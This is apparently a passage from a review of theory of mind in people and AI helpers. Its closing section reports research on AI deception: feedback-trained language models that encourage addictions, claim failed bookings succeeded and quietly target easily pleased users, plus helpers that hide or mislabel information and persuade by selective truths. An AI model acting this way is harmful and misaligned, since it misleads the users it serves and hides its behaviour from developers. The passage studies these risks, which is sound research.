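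*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) gives the original figures. Listeners tried to move the hidden object in 30% of the critical cases, and 71% of listeners did so at least once in four cases. No listener tried to move a hidden object that nobody would call "tape", such as a battery. An earlier eye-tracking study, *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), found that listeners considered objects the director could not see.

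An inverse planner with a correct model of the director's view would not make this mistake, because the director cannot be referring to an object she doesn't know is there. Her ignorance was also easy to notice. According to *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, the 2003 experimenters had listeners put the object in an opaque bag themselves and gave the director a false belief about it, but neither measure reduced the errors.

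*Error rate on the director's task* lists three points at which a listener can fail: working out the other person's perspective, keeping it in mind and using it. Later experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in using it. Listeners did much better when given a clear worked example at the start. Instructions that emphasised using the speaker's view also helped, but instructions about suppressing one's own view did not.

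Hawkins and Goodman defend the listeners. A director who knows that some objects are hidden from her would normally choose her words carefully, but the experimenters had given this director a vague script. A listener who expects careful wording will pick the object that best fits the words, and "tape" fits the roll better than the cassette. To test this explanation, they repeated the experiment online, both with the original script and with directors who chose their own words. Hawkins and colleagues then did the same with 116 pairs.

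| Experiment | Director's words | Listener tried to move the hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar, Lin and Barr | Scripted | 30% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Scripted | 43% |
| Hawkins and Goodman | Her own | 24% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Scripted | 51% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Her own | 20% |

Speakers adjust for what they cannot see. In a separate experiment with 83 pairs of participants, speakers used 1.25 more words on average when curtains hid part of the grid from them, even though a shorter description would have identified the right object among those they could see. Many of the remaining errors with natural speech came from a few difficult pairs of objects. When Hawkins and Goodman excluded two hairbrushes and two erasers, the error rate fell from 24% to 10%.

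Hawkins and colleagues also put the defence into a formal model. The listener gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to the speaker's perspective and the rest to their own. The best weight is the one that maximises

expected accuracy − β × w

where β is the effort of taking the other person's perspective (and not the rationality parameter of softmax choice). If β is 0, the listener should consider only what the speaker can see. At β = 0.1, the best weight in their simulation was 0.55, so a sensible listener would still rely partly on their own view.

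This explains why listeners make the mistake, but it is still a mistake, because the director cannot mean an object she has never seen, however vague she is. The model also predicts that listeners will make more effort once they discover that the director is vague. Errors did fall from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth, but listeners were told about each error and tried again, so practice alone could have caused the drop.

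The size of the bias also depends heavily on the task. Rubio Fernandez (2017) notes that adults made virtually no errors in the communication game that Keysar's group adapted.

### A fast system and a slow one

People often read one another's minds quickly, in the middle of a conversation or a football match, but inverse planning takes a lot of computation. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for mindreading. An efficient system, which adults share with infants, tracks simple belief-like states, such as where someone last saw an object. A flexible system develops later, takes more effort and can handle beliefs of any kind.

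The efficient system should have blind spots, and an experiment with three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults found one. Participants' quick glances showed which action they expected from another person. These expectations did not account for that person's false belief about what an object was, as opposed to where it was. To account for it, participants would have had to understand that the object looked different from the other person's position. Their considered spoken answers were more flexible.

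If this account is right, the three formalisms describe the slow system at best. But much of the evidence for a fast system that tracks beliefs comes from eye movements, and those results have often failed to replicate. The original study found that 25-month-olds look towards the place where a person with a false belief is about to search. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) did not find the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds, or in a preregistered test with 78 children aged 25 months. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) concluded that the method does not reliably get children to predict actions at all.

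*Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* also lists failed replications of two other kinds of test: those that measure how long infants look at surprising events and those in which infants interact with an adult. In *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019) call the replication results for eye-movement tests "a complex and puzzling mixture of successful, partial and non-replications".

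Another line of evidence comes from the dot task, in which people report how many dots they can see while a figure on the screen sees a different number. The figure's view can interfere with their answers. This looks like automatic mindreading, but *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* suggests that the interference may come from switching between perspectives and holding both in memory. It may disappear when no trials ask about the figure's view.

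Defenders can reply that a faulty test does not show that an ability is missing, and the two-lab paper states that its results leave open whether infants have a theory of mind. Still, there is little reliable evidence that an automatic system tracks beliefs. Designers may have good reasons to pair a fast predictor with a slower model of beliefs, since this saves computation, but they cannot yet justify the design by claiming that people work the same way.

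### Knowing before believing

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued in 2021 that people represent what others know earlier and more easily than what others believe. In a POMDP, by contrast, belief is basic, and knowledge is the special case in which a belief is confident and correct.

A simpler observer could just record, for each fact, whether the other person knows it. In the kitchen, it would record that Ana probably doesn't know where the coffee is, which gives it no reason to expect her to go left rather than right. Suppose, as before, that there is a 0.9 chance that she missed the swap. This observer would then put the probability that she goes left at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.46 if she wants coffee, and at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.54 if she wants tea. If she goes left, it therefore gives coffee a probability of 0.46. The helper that tracked her belief gave it 0.80, because someone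 who thinks the coffee is still on the left will go there to get it.

Some evidence from infants fits the simpler observer. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) tried to build on earlier looking-time experiments and found that 18-month-olds seemed to have no clear expectation about what a person with a false belief would do. They suggest that infants may track knowledge and ignorance without consistently representing what others believe.

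A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, then tested knowledge and ignorance directly. According to the German research funder DFG, 47 laboratories in 17 countries took part. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* reports that the eye movements of 703 adults differed clearly depending on whether a character knew where something was, but those of 521 toddlers did not differ as predicted. The adult result shows that people track knowledge spontaneously. It does not show that knowledge comes before belief, and the toddler result does not support that claim.

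Defenders of Bayesian models can also account for an early reliance on knowledge. Most everyday beliefs are true, so it makes sense for an observer to start by assuming that other people believe what is true, until there is a reason to consider other possibilities. Ana's helper has such a reason because Ana was out of the kitchen during the swap. A POMDP observer can have this starting assumption as its prior.

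For some kinds of help, the helper only needs to know what the user doesn't know. It can tell Ana "I've swapped the tea and the coffee" without working out where she thinks either of them is.

### How many steps people take

An interactive POMDP can represent any number of layers of "she thinks that I think", but people use only a few. In one guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, they will average 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, and many were close to 33 or 22. Most people therefore seemed to take one or two steps of this reasoning.

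These guesses don't show how many steps people can take, because a low level can reflect limited ability or a realistic view of the other players. A player who could reason through ten steps would still guess about 25 if she expected everyone else to average 37.

*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) cites several experiments in which adults struggled with higher-order reasoning. The difficulty depends on the task. Ben Meijering and colleagues, whose work it cites, reported in 2011 that adults did much better at second-order reasoning in a game when the training and layout supported each step.

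The formalism can accommodate all this, because its designer chooses the level at which the reasoning stops. A helper runs into problems only if it relies on users to reason through more levels than they do. For example, the pragmatic helper in the block-building task relies on its user to anticipate how a literal helper would read each move, but a user who is thinking about the shape she wants may not do this.

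### Deciding whether to watch at all

The formalisms usually assume an observer who is already watching and has nothing else to do, whereas people have to decide whether watching someone is worth the effort. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) extends inverse planning to cover this decision.

In their game, a player has to reach a treasure chest behind a coloured barrier. Passing the barrier requires an amulet, which only one of several wizards has. Another character knows which one, but may be after a different chest. At each turn the player can move, for 3 points, or watch the other character take one step, for 1 point. Approaching a wizard takes a further 5 points. At every turn, the model makes this comparison:

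1. Work out the total cost of acting now, without knowing which wizard has the amulet.
2. For each goal and belief the other character might have, simulate where it will go, how many steps of watching would reveal the right wizard, and what the rest of the journey would then cost.
3. Average these totals, weighting each by the probability that inverse planning gives to that goal and belief.
4. Watch for one more step if the average is lower than the cost of acting now.

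Suppose there are two wizards, one 2 steps away and the other 4. They are 4 steps apart, and the chest is 3 steps from each. Visiting both wizards and then the chest takes 9 steps and two approaches, which use 37 points. A player who knew where to go would use 20 or 26 points, an average of 23. The model would therefore watch for up to 13 steps.

The researchers recruited 321 people for four experiments and set all the model's parameters in advance. The model scored 0.89 on concordance, which is 1 if the predicted amounts of watching equal the real ones. Three simpler versions, which left out the reasoning about minds, the weighing of downsides or both, scored at most 0.21. When people could watch either an expert or a novice, they preferred the novice on a map where the novice's next few moves would reveal the amulet, and the expert on a map where they would not.

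The same group's earlier version, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), shows that people adjust how long they watch another character. On one map, they watched for 2.86 steps on average. When two more wizards made the character's destination harder to guess, they watched for 7.

However, people consistently watched more than the 2026 model predicted. Ying and colleagues suggest that people may be curious, or may want more evidence than they need. The gap between people and an ideal player may be even wider, because the model's formula for acting alone includes a visit to every wizard who might have the amulet, but a real player can stop at the right one. In the example above, a player who goes to the nearer wizard first has an even chance of finding the amulet there, so a player acting alone loses (20 + 37) / 2 = 28.5 points on average, and only the first five steps of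 watching are worth the points they use.

The model also leaves out the effort of thinking about someone's mind. It deducts a point for each step of watching but nothing for inverse planning. The experiments therefore show that people are selective about when to watch others, which is not quite the same as being selective about when to mentalise. The listener model of Hawkins and colleagues does penalise taking someone's perspective, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of measuring it.

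### Relationships and roles

If two people eat from the same burrito, an ordinary inverse planner infers that both wanted burrito. A human onlooker will also conclude that they are probably a couple or close friends. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added a term to the model that allows for this:

utility = reward − effort − discomfort

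discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here risk is how much an action exposes people to each other, for example through shared saliva or a disclosed secret. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and γ controls how quickly the discomfort falls as intimacy rises.

A small example shows the term's effect. Two people have one cup of tea and can share it or go without. Sharing is worth 3 if they badly want tea and 1 if they only mildly want it, and the two are equally likely. The risk is 2, and β and γ are both 1. Between new acquaintances, with an intimacy of 0, the discomfort is 2, so sharing has a utility of 1 or −1. Under softmax choice, they share with probability 0.73 if they badly want tea and 0.27 if they only mildly want it, so an onlooker who sees them share should be 73% sure that they badly want it. Between close friends, with an intimacy of 0.9,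 the discomfort is only 0.2, and an onlooker who sees them share should be only 58% sure. If the friends don't share, the onlooker can be 84% sure that they only mildly want tea, compared with 73% for the acquaintances.

People's judgements followed the same pattern. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and rated what the characters wanted, how close they were or how much effort the alternatives would take. The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at about 0.99 in each of the three pairs of experiments. Without the discomfort term, the model's predictions hardly changed with the relationship. The weights that Chen and colleagues fitted to stories about food also predicted judgements about sharing beds, earbuds and secrets, with a correlation of 0.98.

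These are remarkable fits, but only to averages. A language model also did some of the hardest work, listing two to four other things the characters might have done and rating each one. Chen and colleagues make no claim about how people do this. They also changed how the model weighted these alternatives after seeing where its first predictions went wrong. All the participants lived in the United States, and sharing a dish may be a weak sign of closeness elsewhere.

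The experiments show that inverse planning can take relationships into account once somebody adds them to the model, but not how an observer discovers that a relationship matters. A guest in Ana's kitchen may stand beside the cupboards without opening them, and a helper with no model of how guests behave will conclude that he doesn't want a drink.

Roles are harder to add. A patient can predict that the doctor will ask about symptoms without considering what this particular doctor wants or believes, because asking is part of the job. Chen and colleagues leave such cases for later work and suggest that people may think about them in a separate way. A designer could represent a role as a short program, like those ROTE generates for routines, or as a strong prior over what someone in that role will do. Either would predict the question about symptoms, but when the doctor does something unexpected,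 the helper would still need a model of this doctor's beliefs and wants.

### Starting from oneself

According to simulation theory, people predict others by pretending to be in their position. Inverse planning is compatible with this, because the planner an observer runs on another person's beliefs and wants could be either a general theory of how people choose or the observer's own way of deciding. The difference should appear in people's errors, since an observer who uses their own mind may fail to set aside their own knowledge.

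The Sandbox Task measures this kind of leak. Someone buries an object in a long box of sand, and another person moves it while the first is away. Participants mark where the first person thinks the object is, and the experimenter measures how far the mark shifts towards its real position. Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018), in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions*, found no evidence that the shift depended on whether participants were asked what the person remembered, what they believed or where they would look. The task therefore does not firmly support a distinctive bias in reasoning about beliefs.

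Evidence from the brain is also inconclusive. Mirror neurons, which respond both when an animal acts and when it sees the same action, once seemed to be the mechanism behind simulation. Cuzzolin cites brain-stimulation research suggesting that the areas containing them help people distinguish types of grip, but not interpret an action's purpose. He concludes that neuroscience cannot yet do much to guide the design of a machine theory of mind.

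Even if people do simulate one another, a helper that never forgets where it put the coffee would be a poor stand-in for Ana.

### What to copy, what to predict and what to leave out

Human selectivity is worth copying. A helper can usually assume that Ana knows what is in her own kitchen, and start a more computationally demanding calculation when something changes while she is away. Sensitivity to relationships is also worth copying, because a helper without it will misread a guest's politeness or read a private message aloud in front of him.

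A helper should predict that its user will sometimes listen egocentrically. Suppose the helper's camera shows one jar, but Ana can see two, and the helper asks her to pass "the jar". If she gives a weight of 0.55 to the camera's view and 0.45 to her own, from which she would pick either jar at random, she will pass the wrong one with probability 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. If a mistake lowers utility by 1, the helper should say "the blue jar" as long as the extra word lowers utility by less than 0.225. A helper that assumed she would always work out what it could see would leave the word out. For the same reason, the helper should not expect her to decode signals that take several steps of reasoning.

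The helper does not need this bias. If Ana says "put the mug away" and there is a second mug she cannot see, the helper should put away the one she can see. Keeping a separate record of what she has seen is hard for a busy person but takes a computer very little memory.

Developers could still build in the bias by accident. If they train a helper to reproduce listeners' choices in the director task, it will learn to reach for the hidden tape. Average human judgements are a suitable training target for a model that predicts how Ana will interpret the helper, but to train a model that infers her beliefs, developers need a record of what she saw or what she says she believes.

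## Deception and manipulation by helpers that model their users

To correct Ana's mistake about the coffee, her helper has to know what she believes and predict how its words will change that belief. A helper built to mislead her would need the same abilities. Children in Wimmer and Perner's study used a character's false belief to predict what he would say, both when he was helping and when he was lying.

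### One model, two uses

A helper that plans with a model of Ana takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(b′ | a) × R(what Ana does if she believes b′)

where b′ is a belief she might hold after the action. The first factor is the helper's theory of mind, and it is the same whatever the helper is for. The objective enters only through the reward R. Suppose Ana wants coffee and is walking to the wrong cupboard. If R counts whether she gets her coffee, the helper should tell her where it is. If R counts packets of tea sold, the helper should tell her that the coffee has run out.

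A helper can also change beliefs without speaking. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave language models lists of beliefs to create in characters, such as Liam's belief that Ava is in the break room. The models could control what each character saw by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants.

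Models and people were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones, since creating a false belief usually requires keeping someone from seeing the truth. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, so this difficulty may not protect users from more capable models. The characters obeyed every instruction, and the tasks gave no reason for creating the beliefs, so the results measure how well models and people can create beliefs, not how inclined they are to do so.

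### A buyer who hides her tastes

Alon and colleagues studied where the inclination might come from. They used interactive POMDPs, in which each agent models the other, to simulate a buyer and a seller who meet once:

1. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. She gains what the fruit is worth to her, minus the distance.
2. The seller has seen her choice and knows both distances, but does not know her tastes. He sets a price for each fruit.
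3. The buyer buys one fruit and gains its worth minus its price. The seller gains the price.

The two fruits' values to her add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Both agents maximise their own reward, and neither reward includes a term for deception.

Suppose the apple is worth 1 to her and is 2 steps away, while the orange is worth 9 and is 8 steps away. If she takes the orange, she gains 9 − 8 = 1. A seller who assumes that she always takes the better option concludes that the orange is worth at least 8 to her, and charges 8. She buys it and gains another 1, for a total of 2.

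If she takes the apple instead, she loses 1. The seller concludes only that the apple is worth at least 2 to her, so he charges about 5 for each fruit. She then buys the orange and gains 4, for a total of 3. A buyer who can foresee the seller's inference should start with the fruit she doesn't want.

Alon and colleagues added one level of reasoning at a time. They number the levels from −1, so their numbers are one lower than these:

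| Level | Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buyer | Ignores the seller and takes the better fruit at each stage |
| 1 | Seller | Takes her choice at face value and infers her tastes from it |
| 2 | Buyer | Chooses so as to mislead a level-1 seller |
| 3 | Seller | Discounts any choice that a level-2 buyer might have faked |
| 4 | Buyer | Tries to mislead a level-3 seller, with little room to do so |

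The buyer starts to deceive the seller at level 2, and the seller starts to distrust her at level 3. A level-2 buyer always takes a fruit that is very close, whatever her tastes, so the level-3 seller ignores that choice. If she walks past it, he treats this as strong evidence that she likes the farther one.

Alon and colleagues used information theory to measure these effects. The information gained from seeing the buyer's choice is the mutual information between that choice and her tastes. In the example, if the apple's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a level-0 buyer takes the orange 20% of the time, and seeing her choice provides 0.72 bits of information. The gain is zero for a buyer who always takes the apple.

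To measure distrust, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the seller's belief after the choice and q is his belief before it. When a level-1 seller sees the buyer take the orange, he narrows his estimate of her tastes to a fifth of the possible range, which is a divergence of log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. For a seller who ignores the choice, the divergence is 0. The divergence between the buyer's real policy and the one the seller attributes to her measures how badly she has misled him. This second divergence was large when a level-2 buyer faced a level-1 seller, and much smaller one level further up.

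These are simulations without human participants, and each agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it. Suspicion is harmful when that assumption is wrong. Alon and colleagues cite their earlier work on a repeated game, in which agents that overestimated each other's sophistication stopped trusting each other and lost reward. They attribute the deception in the simulations to the combination of theory of mind and conflicting rewards. If the seller gained whenever the buyer did, the buyer would have no reason to hide her tastes.

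### Helpers that learn from approval

A helper's reward can conflict with its user's interests even if nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to earn approval from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the model more likely to produce replies like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less likely to produce replies like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

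The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge | Supporting the urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
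| A user is unsure about trying something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

The original model was safety-trained and seldom behaved this way, except in some of its advice about risks. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also developed it.

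Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with a mix of users, some of whom were "gameable", meaning that they would reward this. Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their addictions while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small calculation shows why it matters whether a model can tell users apart. Suppose encouragement earns a rating of 9 from gameable users and 2 from others, while responsible advice earns 5 and 8. If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, encouragement earns a higher average only when more than 60% of users are gameable. A model that can distinguish them does best by encouraging every gameable user, however few there are. If 2% of users are gameable, this raises the average rating by only 0.08, which a developer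 watching the average would hardly notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this kind of change either.

This targeting required little theory of mind. In one variant, gameable users differed from the others only in liking red instead of blue, and the model learned to target them even faster than when their descriptions called them gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

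Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

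The study cannot show how often this would happen with real users, because the users were simulated and some of the situations were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues do cite another study with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince people that wrong answers were right. They also point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

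### What assistance games change

In an assistance game, the reward depends on the user's actual goal, so a helper gets no reward for telling the user that a ticket is booked when it isn't. This removes the incentive to win approval by lying.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the helper gains by revealing its own failures. The helper tries to install some software and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if not. Without a report from the helper, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the helper turns on error messages first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and her expected reward is 0.5. The helper receives the same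 reward as the user, so it turns the messages on.

This argument depends on the reward tracking the user's goal. With real people, developers have to base the reward on a rating or a judge's score instead, and an error in either can mean that the helper again earns more reward by lying.

Emmons and colleagues also prove that a helper with exactly the right reward may still have reason to hide information from its user. They define an action as interfering with the user's observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and the reward but give her more information.

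A helper may have reason to interfere when it has no other way to tell the user something it knows. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of software versions, some of which will not work on her computer. The helper knows which ones, and can remove versions from the list but cannot send her a message. If only one of four versions works, a user who chooses at random succeeds 25% of the time with the full list, and every time if the helper removes the other three.

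A user who knows the helper's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though removing a version looks like withholding information. Emmons and colleagues prove that the helper never has to reduce what the user can learn overall if both use the best policies and she knows the helper's. If the helper can tell her which versions work, it doesn't need to remove any.

The helper might also interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that both have ordinary processors, and the helper will later choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors. If it falsely labels one of today's computers as having graphics processors, her choice will reveal which type she prefers. If the right type is worth 10 to her and the right brand is worth 1, the false label may lead her to the wrong brand, an expected loss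 of 0.5, but it saves the helper from guessing the type later, an expected gain of 5. On average, the false label leaves her better off by 4.5. The helper could avoid deceiving her by asking what she prefers, but Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision would be tiresome.

A third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From the full manual she can learn which is better and by how much, but from a summary she can learn only which is better. If she chooses by softmax with β = 1, her expected utility is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

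The user makes more mistakes with the manual than with the summary because a softmax user is careless when little is at stake. If the manual tells her that the better setting is worth only 1, she chooses the wrong one 27% of the time. The summary hides this, so she takes more care and is wrong only 2% of the time. Emmons and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't take length into account. It also doesn't show whether real users behave like this.

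### When hiding information harms the user

In all these examples the helper interferes for the user's benefit, and she gains on average, but the gain depends on the accuracy of the helper's model of her. Emmons and colleagues simulated a shop with five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The user sees one number for every product, and the helper sees the other number for two of them. The helper can hide any of the products. When users chose almost at random, its best policy was to hide four of the five, in effect choosing for them.

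In that game, a random choice is worth 1.00 on average, and the helper's choice is worth 1.21. But a user who always picks the best product she can see would get 1.33 if the helper left her alone. A helper that mistakes a careful user for a careless one therefore takes away her choice and leaves her worse off.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the helper's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But few real users know that policy. Someone who assumes the shortened software list is complete will think the missing versions are unavailable. That mistake does no harm today, but it could mislead her when she sets up another computer. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a helper could tell users when it is interfering and let them switch the interference off.

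### Telling help from manipulation

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) calls for a framework to distinguish helpful from harmful ways of adapting to a user's state of mind. Such a framework would have to cover at least whether the helper conveys the truth, whether the user knows how it is influencing her, and whose goal the influence serves.

Truthfulness alone does not prevent manipulation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. The target initially prefers a second proposal, and would prefer the third if it knew everything. The persuader can therefore win by revealing two true facts and withholding the rest.

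| Influence | True? | Does the user know? | Whose goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling Ana where the coffee is | Yes | Yes | Hers |
| Silently shortening the software list | Yes, but incomplete | No | Hers |
| Mislabelling a computer to learn her preference | No | No | Hers |
| Revealing only the convenient facts | Yes, but incomplete | No | The persuader's |
| Saying that a failed booking worked | No | No | The helper's rating |

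One useful test is whether the influence would still work if the helper explained it. Telling Ana about the swap works just as well if she knows why the helper is telling her, and the shortened list works better when explained. The mislabelled computer and the false booking both work only if the user doesn't find out.

Some harmful influence passes this test, though. A user with a gambling habit may welcome encouragement even if he knows the chatbot gives it to please him. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that don't challenge existing political views. A helper can serve one of these goals only by undermining the other. To decide which matters more, it must judge what the user would want on reflection, which requires much more than inferring a reward from behaviour.

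### Whether helpers should understand minds well

Street sets out the case for helpers with a strong theory of mind. When someone asks for help with a tax return, such a helper could tell whether they want an adviser, a completed form or a lesson in how taxes work. It could also pitch an explanation at the right level and leave out what the person already knows. But the same understanding could help it deceive people, flatter them or make them emotionally dependent on it. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds a risk to privacy, since language models can already infer a writer's age, education and income level from ordinary text.

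The results from the persuasion game support both sides. Moore and colleagues first used a simple program as the target, which responded only to relevant facts. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded, where chance was about 10%:

| Persuader | Has to find out what the target knows and values | Sees what the target knows and values |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People | 29% | 22% |

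Information about the target's mind made o3 far more effective, which is a good reason to keep such information from any system that serves somebody else's goals. However, o3 persuaded human targets more often than human persuaders did. The difference was significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people without reasoning much about their minds, for example through rhetoric. Weakening a helper's theory of mind would therefore not make it harmless, as the model that targeted people who liked red also suggests. It would also cause accidental harm, because a helper that cannot foresee what Ana will conclude from its silence may mislead her even with no incentive to.

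Nguyen suggests keeping the useful abilities and removing the dangerous ones, for instance by making a model unlearn them. This will be difficult where a useful ability and a dangerous one depend on the same inference, such as working out that Ana has missed the swap.

Gurney takes a middle position, proposing that a helper should reason about minds only when the situation calls for it. One of his conditions is that the parties have different information, since otherwise there is nothing to infer. Under this rule, Ana's helper would not keep a profile of her all the time, which would limit how much it learns about her. But the rule would not protect her from deception, because a difference in information also makes deception possible.

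Developers can instead restrict what the helper's reward depends on. Ana's helper needs a record of what she has seen in the kitchen, but they don't have to reward it for finding out which users are easiest to please.
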